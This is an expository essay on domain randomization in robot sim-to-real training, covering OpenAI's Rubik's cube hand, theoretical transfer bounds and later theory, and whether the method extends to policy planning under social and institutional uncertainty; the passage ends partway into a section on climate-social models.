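# Whether domain randomization can extend from physical parameters to social and institutional uncertainty

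## Domain randomization and what it achieved with robots

Domain randomization is a method for training robots in simulation. Engineers train a robot's controller in many simulated worlds with randomly chosen physical properties, so that the real world is just one more variation. The method has worked well enough with robots to suggest a much broader use. Planners could express their uncertainty about people, organizations and politics as ranges, such as the share of a population that will comply with a rule or the number of months a ministry will take to act. They could then test a plan in thousands of simulated worlds drawn from those ranges and hope that it holds up in the real one. Whether that hope is reasonable depends partly on what the method achieved with robots and what it needed to achieve it.

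A simulator is a program that stands in for the world during training. In robotics it is usually a physics engine, which computes where the bodies in a scene will be a few milliseconds later, based on their positions and the forces on them, and then repeats the calculation. A parameter is a number in the simulator that the engineers can set, such as the mass of a cube or the delay between a command and the motor's response. A range is a lower and an upper limit for one parameter. The control policy, which is unrelated to public policy, is the learned rule that picks the robot's next action. Today it is usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands.

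The network learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. In each episode, which is one run at the task from start to finish, it receives a numerical reward for progress and a penalty for mistakes such as dropping the object. The training program then adjusts the network to make the actions that earned more reward more likely. This takes far more attempts than most real robots could make or withstand, so engineers want a simulator.

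Simulators are always somewhat wrong. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a review by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), attributes the errors to omitted physical effects, poorly estimated parameters, and numerical approximations. Trial-and-error learning makes the problem worse, because a learner will exploit quirks of the simulator that do not exist in reality. Simulators also often underestimate friction, and a control policy trained in such a simulator may send commands too weak to get the real robot moving at all. The sim-to-real gap is how much worse a control policy performs in reality than the best policy for the real world would.

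### The training procedure

Engineers first calibrate the simulation. They measure the real robot, or send the same commands to the robot and its simulated copy and adjust the copy until the two move alike. This gives a best guess for each parameter, and around each guess they set a range wide enough to allow for measurement errors and differences between floors, motors or days. At the start of each episode, the program draws a value from every range, and together these values define one simulated world. The control policy, a neural network, acts in that world without direct information about the values, and the training program updates the network. Training repeats this process with new values, often for billions of simulated time steps. The engineers then copy the finished network onto the real robot, where it runs with no further training.

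Muratore and colleagues write the aim of all this as an average. Let $\xi$ be the list of parameter values that defines a world, $p(\xi)$ the distribution from which the program draws it, and $\theta$ the adjustable numbers inside the control policy. In a single world, the expected total reward is

$$J(\theta,\xi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_{\xi}(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $r_{\xi}(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, typically a little below one, that makes early rewards count for more. Domain randomization looks for the $\theta$ that maximizes the average of this quantity over the worlds:

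$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big].$$

The outer average is the key change from ordinary reinforcement learning. A control policy that performs very well in one world but fails in the others scores worse than one that copes nearly everywhere. But engineers choose the weights in the average, so a policy can score well while failing badly in worlds that $p(\xi)$ makes rare. If the real world is one of those, the score is misleading. Theorists have worked out conditions under which a good average does carry over to the real world. Muratore and colleagues also point out that in Bayesian terms the distribution over simulators represents uncertainty about the world. On that reading, the formula isn't specific to physics, and $\xi$ could include a compliance rate as well as a friction coefficient without changing the mathematics.

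*CrossBFM* (Do, Phuong and colleagues, 2026) trained three humanoid robots to imitate recorded human movements, using randomization ranges that included the following.

| What varies | Range |
|---|---|
| Mass added to the pelvis | −3 to +3 kg |
| Shift in the pelvis's centre of mass | up to 2.5 cm on one axis, 5 cm on the other two |
| Motor strength | 0.8 to 1.2 times the normal value |
| Friction coefficient of the feet | 0.3 to 1.2 |
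| Constant error in the joint-angle sensors | −0.01 to +0.01 radians |
| Delay before the motors respond | 0 to 4 simulation steps (0 to 20 milliseconds) |
| Random shove, every 1 to 3 seconds | up to 0.5 m/s sideways or forward, 0.2 m/s vertically, plus some rotation |

Nearly everything here is a physical quantity that an engineer could measure. With 4,096 simulated worlds running in parallel, training took under ten hours per robot on a single consumer graphics card. The average error in joint angle was 0.221 radians on one of the real robots, about 9% higher than the 0.202 in simulation. This comparison is loose because the real test used five motion clips, while the simulated figure is the same one that Do and colleagues report for their main simulation test, and the two tests may not cover the same movements.

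Muratore and colleagues recommend using prior knowledge to choose a short list of essential parameters to randomize first, such as the terrain and foot-ground contact for walking robots, or gusts of wind for drones. A short list also saves computing, because the computation needed to estimate the average grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The most common approach is to draw the values once per episode, though they acknowledge that this has no rigorous theoretical justification. Changing the values at every time step can cause obvious problems. For example, if the sizes of stacked cubes changed at every step, the cubes would overlap or separate, and the scene would move for no physical reason. Adding too little noise is pointless, while adding too much prevents learning.

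### From noisy sensors to random physics

The idea is older than deep learning. Muratore and colleagues credit Jakobi and colleagues with what was arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot. In 1995, Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to the simulated sensors and motors during learning. Jakobi worked in evolutionary robotics, a field in which programs breed controllers by selection over many generations. In 1997 he proposed the radical envelope of noise hypothesis, which holds that "it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete" the simulations are, because controllers that evolve to be reliably fit in them will still work in reality. The later experiments with robot hands are a good test of how literally to take this very strong claim.

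Jakobi added noise to the sensors and motors, whereas the newer methods vary the parameters of the simulator itself. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) did this for vision in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image, using simulated pictures that were not meant to look realistic. Each picture had random colours and patterns on the objects, table, floor and robot, random lighting, a slightly different camera position, and up to ten irrelevant objects to distract the network. They argued that with enough variety, the real world "may appear to the model as just another variation".

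Tobin and colleagues then tested the detectors on 480 webcam images of eight geometric shapes. The detectors located the objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, accurately enough for a robot to pick objects out of clutter. In simulation, the average error was 0.3 to 0.5 cm. Most of the networks started from weights trained on ordinary photographs, but random starting weights worked as well in most cases.

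Domain randomization is easier to apply to vision than to dynamics, meaning the masses, frictions and delays that govern how things move. If the simulator gets a table's colour wrong, the table is still in the right place, but if it gets friction wrong, an object ends up in the wrong place, the next action starts from there, and the error grows. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) lists the groups who applied the method to dynamics. Peng and colleagues (2018) were among the first. The list also includes the team's own earlier work at the AI company OpenAI, in which a robot hand turned a block to a requested orientation. The team then moved on to the Rubik's cube.

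### The Rubik's cube

The robot was a five-fingered hand about as complex as a human one, with 20 joints that the control policy could move. An existing program worked out the sequence of moves to solve the puzzle, and the control policy had to carry them out without dropping the cube. Each move was either a quarter turn of the top face or a flip that brought another face to the top.

For the block, the team had tuned the ranges by hand, alternating between the simulator and the robot. This becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows, so for the cube they wrote a procedure called automatic domain randomization, which sets the ranges itself. Training begins in a single simulated world, with values the team had measured on the real robot, so every range starts at zero width. From then on, about half of the simulated runs also serve as tests. In each test, the program picks a parameter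 at random, fixes it at either the lower or upper end of its range with equal probability, and draws all the other parameters from their current ranges. Then it runs the control policy and counts how many goals the hand reaches. Once it has 240 counts for one end of a range, it averages them. If the average is 20 or more, the program moves that boundary outward by a small step. If it is 10 or fewer, the program moves the boundary back inward, and otherwise it leaves the boundary unchanged.

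One step shifts the boundary for the cube's size by only about 0.3%, but over months of training the ranges became very wide. By the end, the simulated cube measured anywhere from 4.9 to 6.6 cm across and weighed from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity ran from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, where the real value is 9.8. A robot on Earth will never encounter such extremes of gravity, but Akkaya and colleagues wanted wide ranges because they hypothesized that a network of limited size, unable to memorize a separate solution for every simulated world, has to learn to adjust to whichever one it is in. Widening the ranges gradually also made training faster. New control policies trained from scratch on fixed ranges progressed more slowly, and the wider the ranges, the slower the progress.

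This loop uses no data from the real robot. It widens the ranges wherever the control policy performs well in simulation, whether or not the real values lie in that direction. To the extent that the ranges came to include the real values, it was because training started close to them.

The team randomized five kinds of things. They varied the simulator's own physics, such as sizes, masses and friction, as well as effects that the physics engine lacks and the team wrote themselves, such as delays and slack in the motors. They added noise to the control policy's observations, and they varied the lights, cameras and materials in the images for the separate vision network. They also applied random forces to try to deal with physics that nobody had modelled, which makes this fifth kind the most interesting for the wider question.

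Akkaya and colleagues noted that automatic randomization cannot vary an effect that is missing from the simulator. To address this, they added a second neural network with random weights, which they never trained. It took in the positions of the fingertips and the state of the cube, and its output altered the motor commands and pushed and twisted each of the small pieces that make up the cube. The program drew new weights at the start of every episode and kept them fixed until the end, so the disturbances followed an arbitrary but consistent rule within each episode. The procedure that set the other randomization ranges also set the strength of these disturbances. The team had also tried opponents trained to make the control policy fail. To their surprise, the untrained networks gave better results when they moved the policy to a different set of simulated worlds, which they attributed to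 the diversity of the random networks.

This trick relies on the fact that anything the simulator leaves out, such as a snagging edge or a stretched tendon, ultimately acts on the cube as a force or a torque. The engineers can therefore randomize the effect without knowing the cause. It is much less obvious what the equivalent of force would be in a model of a parliament.

The control policy also had a memory, which carried information from one moment to the next within an episode. It was not given the cube's size or weight, so it could learn these only from how the cube behaved in the hand. To test whether it did, the team ran 10,000 simulated trials of 50 flips each. The first flip took the longest, and the average then settled at about 4 seconds, some 1.6 seconds faster than the first. When the team wiped the memory partway through a trial, or suddenly picked new random values for the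 physics, flips slowed down and then sped up again. When they disabled a joint partway through, failures jumped and then gradually declined, though the control policy never did quite as well as in trials where the joint was broken from the start.

The team also trained small networks to read the memory. Within seconds of the start, these networks could predict whether the cube was larger or smaller than average with over 80% accuracy. Their accuracy for the cube's weight was only 50 to 60%, where guessing gives 50%. The team suggests that weight matters less for this task, and that the memory stores information useful for the task.

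So the policy deployed on the robot was closer to a procedure for finding out which environment it is in than to a fixed set of movements that works tolerably in all of them. But it has to act before it has found out. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the public announcement of the work, notes that the hand was much more likely to fail during the first few moves. These early failures hardly matter with a cube, since somebody can pick it up and put it back.

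### What the hand could do

The team tested each control policy in ten trials on the real robot, using the same randomly chosen scramble each time. To save labour, they started from a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is just as hard. The full sequence needed 43 successful moves, 26 of them face rotations. They also recorded how often the hand completed half the sequence (22 moves), which they equate to solving a cube that needs 15 face rotations.

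| Training | How the system sensed the cube's faces | Average successful moves | 15-rotation scramble | 26-rotation scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned ranges, about two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, about two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months, best control policy | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
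| The same best control policy | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The well-known success rates of 60% for half the sequence and 20% for the whole sequence come from ten trials. They are imprecise, since a 95% confidence interval for two successes in ten runs from about 3% to 56%. The cube used in those trials also had electronic sensors inside that reported the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the hand completed half the sequence twice and never completed all of it.

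The table does not isolate the effect of automatic randomization either. Neither of the two control policies with equal training got halfway. The policies that succeeded had trained for months at a larger scale, while the team kept improving the simulator and changing the network.

The easier block task allows a cleaner comparison. Its score is the number of requested orientations the hand reaches in a row, up to 50. The 2018 control policy, trained with hand-tuned ranges, had averaged 18.8 on the robot. After the team modified the hand and rebuilt parts of the simulator, the same policy averaged 4.0 on the modified robot. A new policy trained in the new simulator with the old hand-tuned ranges scored 42.5 in simulation and 2.7 on the robot. Another, with automatic ranges and the same amount of training, scored 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the robot. Akkaya and colleagues say the new hand-tuned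 policy failed on the robot because they had not retuned the ranges by hand to match the new hardware.

I would not want to be a planner looking at only the first number in each pair.

Anyone who saw only the simulated scores would have chosen the hand-tuned version, which did about a fifth as well on the robot. The team found this out by testing on a real robot, but a planner who simulates a one-off reform has no equivalent test.

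The evidence that randomization itself makes transfer to the real world possible is stronger for vision. A vision network trained without it misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation but by 129 degrees on real images, an error too large for the estimate to be useful. A network trained with randomization was off by 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 in reality.

The team also interfered with the hand while it was working on the cube. They put a rubber glove on it, strapped some of its fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. They had not trained it for any of this. OpenAI reports that the hand still managed several rotations and flips under every condition, but acknowledges that it did not perform at its best. The team kept no count, so the tests show that the hand can cope with such interference, but not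 how often.

The disturbances are also more like the training conditions than they appear. A glove changes friction and the shape of the fingers, and a poke from a giraffe is a force. The simulated worlds had varied friction, shapes and forces a great deal. Still, the result counts in the method's favour, because varying the kind of push a giraffe gives was enough, without anyone having to anticipate the giraffe itself.

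### How much of the real world went into the training

The control policy never trained on data from the real robot, but the team that built its simulator had access to the robot throughout. They used measurements to set the starting value of every range. When they compared the real hand with the simulated one, they saw that the joints moved differently, and that the two end joints of each finger bent together in the simulator but not in the real hand. They added tendons and pulleys to the simulated fingers and tuned the parameters until the recorded movements matched more closely.

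On a simplified cube with two movable faces, a control policy trained in the old simulator averaged 4.8 face rotations on the robot, and one trained in the improved simulator averaged 14.3, over ten trials each. This threefold gain from a more accurate model is hard to reconcile with Jakobi's claim that inaccuracy does not matter.

Akkaya and colleagues matched the simulated cube's dynamics only loosely to those of a real one and relied on randomization to cover the remaining differences. They still had to bevel the edges of the simulated pieces, because sharp edges made the faces jam far too easily. On the physical robot, they set the motors' torque limits by hand, strengthened parts that kept breaking, and built a monitoring system to catch faults during trials.

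OpenAI's system practiced the cube for roughly 13,000 years in simulation, but the first simulated solution came quickly. According to OpenAI's timeline, the project began in May 2017, and a simulated hand solved the cube that July. A year later, the real hand could manipulate only a block. It did not solve the cube until October 2019, 27 months after the simulated hand and 29 months after the project began.

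## The conditions for transfer and the argument built on them

OpenAI's robot hand could turn a real cube even though it had never touched one during training. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, a control policy trained only in varied simulations must do almost as well in the real world as the best policy for that world. The proofs apply to any system that moves from one state to another in response to actions, whether or not it is physical, so in principle they could apply to an institution such as a government ministry.

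### A set of possible worlds

Chen and colleagues model each world as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a step-by-step decision problem. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. Each episode lasts a fixed number of steps, $H$, called the horizon.

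The simulator is a set of such worlds, which share the same states and actions but differ in the probabilities of what happens next. Chen and colleagues assume that the real world is in the set, but that nobody knows which one it is. As in the usual procedure, each training episode takes place in one world drawn from the set, and every world is equally likely to be drawn. The control policy's actions can depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode.

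In symbols, let $V_w(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in world $w$. Chen and colleagues assume that training succeeds completely and finds the policy $\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}$ with the highest possible average of $V_w(\pi)$ over the worlds. Real training only approximates this. If $w^*$ is the real world and $V^*_{w^*}$ is the most that any policy could expect to earn there, the sim-to-real gap is

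$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=V^*_{w^*}-V_{w^*}(\pi).$$

If the best policy for the real world would earn 90 points and the trained policy earns 80, the gap is 10. Each of the $H$ steps earns at most one point, so the gap cannot exceed $H$, and a guarantee is useful only if it bounds the gap well below $H$.

### How large the gap can be

For a set of $M$ worlds, Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}})=O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^{3}H\log(MH)}\right),$$

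where the $O$ hides a constant factor. The letter $D$ stands for the diameter, which limits how long it takes, on average, to get from any state to any other by the quickest route. The formula requires $D$ to be finite, so the system must be able to get back from anywhere.

The total loss grows with the square root of the horizon $H$, so the loss per step shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{H}$. If an episode is a hundred times longer, the bound on the loss per step is about a tenth as large, ignoring the logarithm. The policy makes its serious mistakes while it is still learning which world it is in, and a longer episode spreads the resulting loss over more steps.

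The guarantee is much stronger if the worlds are easy to tell apart, meaning that for any two worlds there is at least one state and action after which the probabilities of the next state differ clearly. A policy can then visit those states, rule out the wrong worlds, and behave optimally from then on, so the gap grows only with powers of $\log H$. Chen and colleagues show that without such clear differences, some sets of worlds force a gap of order $\sqrt{DMH}$ on every policy.

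The factor $M^3$ comes from the way the bound is proved. Chen and colleagues know only that no other policy has a higher average reward across the $M$ worlds than the trained one. They therefore compare it with a policy they construct, which acts as if it were in the most rewarding world that its observations have not yet ruled out. In every world, this constructed policy loses at most $C$, which is of order $D\sqrt{MH\log(MH)}$. The trained policy's average reward is at least as high, so its average loss is also at most $C$, and its losses across all $M$ worlds add up to at most $MC$. In the worst case, that entire loss falls on the real world. Multiplying $C$ by $M$ turns the $M$ under the square root into $M^3$.

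The bound is useful only for long episodes. A government that makes one decision a month for a four-year term takes 48 steps. Suppose there are only two possible worlds, $D$ is two months, and the hidden constant is one. The bound is then about 84 points, but only 48 can be lost, so the theorem doesn't rule out total failure.

### Why the policy needs a memory

Suppose there are two levers, and only the left one pays a point in one world, while only the right one does in the other. A policy with memory tries one lever, switches if it doesn't pay, and earns at least 99 points in 100 steps. A policy without memory has to choose the same way at every step. It can always pull left, which earns 100 points in one world and nothing in the other, or choose at random and earn about 50 in both.

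The best policy for a single known world needs only the current state, but when the world is unknown, the history of the episode helps identify it. Chen and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, the loss of a policy without memory grows in proportion to the horizon. This fits the behavior of the Rubik's cube hand, which sped up after its first few moves and slowed down again when the team erased its memory.

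Memory helps only if the policy can still act on what it has learned. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that amounts to picking one of $M$ doors. In each world, one door leads to a room that gives a point at every step, and the others lead to rooms that give nothing. The policy cannot leave a room after entering it, and nothing beforehand indicates which door is the right one. With ten doors, even a perfectly trained policy can only guess, so it loses 90% of the available reward on average.

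Here the real world is in the set, the simulator is exact and the training is perfect. The guarantee still fails, because only making the irreversible choice reveals which world the policy is in. No other method could do better with the same information, so the failure isn't specific to domain randomization. A planner facing such a decision needs to learn something before acting, or to find a reversible version of the decision.

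### The cost of adding parameters

Robotics simulators don't have a finite list of worlds. Friction can take any value in its range, so there are infinitely many worlds and the chance of drawing exactly the real one is zero. Chen and colleagues therefore ask how often training draws a world close to it. They assume that the trained policy performs similarly in worlds near the real one, with its total reward changing by at most $L$ for each unit of distance. If "close" means within a distance $\epsilon$, the bound becomes

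$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}})=O\!\left(\frac{D\sqrt{d_e\,H\log(H\,\mathcal{N})}}{\nu(\text{close})}+L\epsilon\right).$$

Here $d_e$ and $\mathcal{N}$ measure how complicated the set of worlds is, and $\nu(\text{close})$ is the probability of drawing a close world. The division by this probability comes from the same argument about averages. If close worlds make up a thousandth of all draws, the policy's loss in them could be a thousand times its average loss over all draws. A looser definition of "close" raises the probability but increases the penalty $L\epsilon$.

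A calculation shows how quickly the probability falls. Suppose the program draws each parameter independently and uniformly from its range, and a value counts as close if it lies in a band around the real value that covers a tenth of the range. A world is close only if all its parameters are close.

| Number of parameters | Chance of a close draw | Expected close draws in a billion episodes |
|---|---|---|
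| 1 | 0.1 | 100 million |
| 3 | 0.001 | 1 million |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.1 |

With ten parameters, a billion episodes would probably not include a single close world. The bound is then useless in practice, because an episode would need more than $10^{20}$ steps to bring it below $H$, even if every other term in the formula were one. A controller that acts a thousand times a second would take about three billion years to complete that many steps.

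Chen and colleagues also describe a case where rarity does cause failure. One action always gives half a point. Another gives a full point in one exceptional world and less than a quarter of a point in every other. With 405 worlds and episodes of 100 steps, trying the second action just once per episode would lose at least a quarter of a point in each of 404 worlds, or 101 points in total, and could gain at most 50 points in the exceptional one. The policy with the best average therefore never tries it. If the exceptional world is the real one, the policy earns 50 points instead of 100 and never observes that the second action is better.

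Testing reforms by simulation can rule out a good one even when the randomized ranges include the true values. If an unusual measure would work in reality but fails in nearly all the simulated worlds, training for the best average result can eliminate it.

### Why robots transfer anyway

Robots trained with dozens of random parameters do sometimes work in reality. One reason is that the bound describes a worst case, in which a policy's entire loss falls on worlds that resemble the real one. Actual worlds and neural networks don't usually produce loss this concentrated. A grip that holds a cube at one level of friction tends to hold it at similar levels, so practice in one world also helps in others.

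Another reason is that "close" can refer to performance instead of parameter values. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues, 2021) describes the hypothesis behind domain randomization as a positive probability of drawing the real world's parameters. For continuous parameters, it replaces the exact real values with a surrounding region in which no policy's performance changes much. That region can span the whole range of a parameter that hardly affects performance. If only two of the ten parameters in the example matter, the chance of a close draw is one in a hundred instead of one in ten billion.

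Related mathematical evidence comes from linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action, plus noise. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) bounds the extra cost a controller incurs when engineers train it over a range of parameters. The bound multiplies the spread of the parameters by the sensitivity of the cost to errors in them, so widening the range of a parameter with little influence adds little to the cost. The Rubik's cube results are consistent with this, since the hand's memory contained a good deal of information about the cube's size but almost none about its weight.

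The claim that most of a robot's parameters hardly matter is still an inference from these results. It could be checked by changing one parameter at a time and recording how much the robot's performance suffers. The same test on ten parameters of a political system would give a similar result only if the outcome depended on few of them, and the length of the list doesn't show how many matter.

### What later theory changes

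Much of the newer theory uses data from the real system to make a close draw more likely. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study a method that fits the distribution of parameters to recorded behaviour before training starts. They prove that, under suitable conditions, the fitted distribution narrows around the true values as the amount of data grows. With enough data, more than half of all draws fall within any chosen distance of the truth. The argument about averages works for any distribution, so dividing by the probability of a close draw would then at most double the bound, however many parameters there are.

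The recorded data must include situations that reveal the parameters. Otherwise, the method can only narrow the parameters to a group of values that fit the data equally well. If the real world lies outside the set, the method still selects the simulator that best fits the data, but that simulator may be a poor guide to situations the data don't cover. Fickinger and colleagues also tighten the 2021 bound for easily distinguished worlds, reducing its dependence on the horizon from $\log^3$ to $\log$, but the factor $M^3$ remains.

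For linear systems, Fujinami and colleagues show that real data can improve domain randomization. Their procedure runs $N$ experiments on the real system, estimates its parameters, and trains over the range of values that remain plausible. Its excess loss falls in proportion to $1/N$, the fastest rate any method can achieve. With few experiments, though, they find that robust control, an older approach that minimizes the worst loss over that range instead of the average, can do better. Planners who have little data and cannot experiment may therefore be better off preparing for bad cases than optimizing for the average.

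Two other papers partly justify the assumption that training finds the best policy. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard training method reaches the best controller for a fixed sample of linear systems, provided the systems do not differ too much. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) shows that training that draws new systems at every step also converges to the best controller, given suitable settings. Neither result covers the large neural networks that control robot hands.

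*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) presents a control policy that keeps refining its estimate of the world after deployment, but the theory still assumes that the real environment falls within the simulated training distribution.

When the simulator is wrong, good performance in it can be dangerous. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) gives a five-state example in which the shortest simulated path to the goal passes through a state from which the real system cannot recover. The best policy in simulation takes that path and fails completely in reality. *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Ultrasound Scanning* (2026) analyses a milder case, in which a robot moves an ultrasound probe towards a target.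 In the simulator, each step brings the probe closer. If the relevant features of the real image respond differently to the probe's movements, each step makes less progress, and if the mismatch is large enough, the probe is no longer guaranteed to reach the target.

### The argument by analogy

The case for rehearsing social and institutional plans in the same way depends on five premises:

1. **Listing.** Everything that matters to the outcome can be written as parameters of a simulator.
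2. **Coverage.** The ranges contain the real values, and enough of the training takes place near them.
3. **Independence.** The parameters do not change because of the plan.
4. **Fidelity.** Given the right parameters, the simulator produces what would really happen.
5. **Recovery.** The plan can learn which world it is in, and early mistakes can be repaired.

The conclusion is that a plan which performs well across the simulated worlds will perform nearly as well in the real world as the best plan for it.

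Chen and colleagues make explicit assumptions that correspond to coverage, independence and recovery. For coverage, they assume that the real world belongs to the set and, when the set is infinite, that training has a reasonable chance of drawing something close to it. For independence, they assume the world stays fixed throughout the episode. For recovery, they require a finite diameter and a policy with memory.

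The analogy adds two conditions: that the possible worlds can be listed and that each is modeled faithfully. Chen and colleagues start with a set of complete worlds, each with an exact probability for everything that could happen next, and assume that the real one is among them. They don't need to explain how to build that set. Roboticists can build an approximate one because physics supplies the equations and they can measure the robot. A planner would need something comparable for a parliament, and the theorem doesn't show how to find it.

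A list of parameters does not have to be perfect to be useful. In *Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots*, Tiboni, Protopapa and colleagues (2023) approximated flexible robots, which can bend in infinitely many ways, with a few parameters, such as friction and a measure of how the material bulges under pressure. They tested the resulting control policies only in simulation. But they knew which physical theory they were simplifying, whereas a planner often has no agreed theory to simplify.

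Independence still allows the world to respond to the policy's actions, as it does in any Markov decision process, so a simulated world can include a ministry that retaliates predictably. The finite-set guarantee also holds for every world in the set, so people could choose their behaviour after hearing about the plan, as long as the result was one of the simulated worlds and they then stuck to it. The guarantee no longer applies if they change the rules of their behaviour partway through or respond in a way that none of the simulated worlds includes.

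If one of the premises is false, the conclusion is no longer guaranteed, but the plan may still succeed. For example, the simulator used to train the Rubik's cube hand left out some of the real physics, so the real world was not strictly one of the simulated worlds, but the hand still solved the cube in some trials. A plan can also succeed because its main action happens to be right in nearly every world, including worlds nobody simulated. Critics who find a false premise have therefore shown that the rehearsal is not sufficient evidence for the plan, but they would need evidence about the plan itself to show that it will fail.

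A planner can also look for a safety guarantee that doesn't depend on the simulator. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) notes that domain randomization alone does not ensure safety at deployment, and proposes a test that uses records from an older policy already known to be safe and still running in the real world. The test gives more weight to records in which the older policy acted as the new one would be likely to act. It then uses the reweighted records to calculate an upper limit on the harm the new policy would cause, and approves the policy only if that limit is low enough. A poor simulator increases the amount of real data the test needs but does not make its approval less reliable.

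The test needs many comparable real episodes, and the new policy can't rely on actions that the old policy never took. A tax office adjusting which returns it audits might have records like that, but a country writing its first constitution would not.

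## Writing social and institutional uncertainty as parameters

Suppose a government plans to make every factory in an industry fit a filter. There are 1,000 factories, each emits 10 tonnes of a pollutant a year, and a working filter removes 8 of those tonnes. If a share $c$ of the factories comply, the rule removes $8{,}000c$ tonnes a year. Nobody knows $c$ in advance, but experience with similar rules might suggest a value between 0.5 and 0.9, so the rule would remove between 4,000 and 7,200 tonnes. Here $c$ is an unknown value, and it is no harder to write as a range than friction is.

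In the formula, the number of factories with filters determines the outcome. But an industry association might persuade a court to suspend the rule, or lobby parliament for exemptions. Inspectors might also make informal deals with the larger factories, which would install filters but run them only during inspections. Compliance on paper could then be 90% while the air barely improved. A planner who doesn't know which of these will happen faces structural uncertainty, meaning doubt about which causes, actors and equations belong in the simulator.

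There are also possibilities that nobody has listed. For example, a planner could easily fail to anticipate a company that rents out mobile filters by the day, which factories hire whenever an inspection is due. Widening the range for $c$ would not add such a company to the simulator.

The listing premise requires planners to write social and institutional uncertainty as parameters. Unknown values cause little difficulty, and unknown structures are easier to write down than they may seem. The premise fails for possibilities that planners haven't listed, unless something more general, such as random shocks, can stand in for them.

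### Thousands of simulated futures

Policy analysts tested plans in large numbers of simulated worlds long before roboticists adopted the term domain randomization. Bankes, who worked at the American research institution RAND, argued in a 1992 note for the US Army, *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, that most systems that concern policymakers cannot be modelled well enough for prediction. *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1993) described exploratory modelling as the use of computational experiments to reason about systems with significant uncertainty. Each experiment shows what follows from the analyst's assumptions.

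Bankes made up a story about what happens when analysts try to predict anyway. The heads of the American armed forces commission a combat simulation meant to include everything that might influence a battle. It grows to several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of input values, so the staff can run only a few cases. Critics keep finding missing or unrealistic details, and each revision makes the program harder to check. Eventually the project fails because it has become too large and complex, and work begins on its successor. A planner who tried to satisfy the listing premise by adding everything would likewise have a simulator too cumbersome to run in the thousands of worlds that randomized rehearsal requires.

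Bankes recommends several small models instead, each built for a particular question. Analysts start with coarse versions and add detail only where it could change the answer. He also warns that analysts tend to model in detail what they know how to model and leave out the rest, a bias that more computing power does not remove. In the filter example, engineers have good data on filters and probably none on informal deals, so their simulator could easily have twenty parameters for the equipment and none for the deals.

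Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, built a method called robust decision making on these ideas. They designed it for deep uncertainty, where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model that connects actions to results, the probabilities of its inputs, or the value of the possible outcomes. Analysts using the method generate hundreds to millions of scenarios and look for strategies that do reasonably well across them. To build the scenarios, Lempert and colleagues sort the parts of the problem under four letters, which would apply to the filter rule as follows.

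| Letter | Meaning | Examples for the filter rule |
|---|---|---|
| X | Uncertainties outside the planners' control | The factories' repair costs, the length of a court case |
| L | Levers, the actions open to the planners | The number of inspections, the size of the fine |
| R | Relationships that connect actions and uncertainties to results | How inspections and fines affect compliance, and how compliance affects emissions |
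| M | Measures of success | Tonnes removed, cost to the factories |

Lempert and colleagues treat a particular choice of relationships and uncertainties as one possible state of the world. Both the equations and the numbers in them can therefore differ between scenarios, whereas in robotics the equations of motion usually stay the same.

Their hope for the method closely resembles the hope behind domain randomization. Ideally, they write, the scenarios will cover a wide enough range that one of them comes close to whatever future occurs, at least for the purpose of choosing a plan. They don't claim that this will always happen, and they warn that the long-term future may depend on factors that are hard to imagine from today's experience.

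People also play a larger part in robust decision making than in training a robot. A computer shows where a strategy fails, and analysts then suggest a better strategy or question the scenario. A person looking at a strange result can notice that something is missing from the simulator, which a neural network in training can't do, so an omission is likely to last longer when training runs without people.

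### A political system in 22 parameters

Most climate models take future climate policy as an external input. Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, instead generate it within the model. In the model, public opinion shapes climate policy, policy changes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and the weather people notice can affect their opinions.

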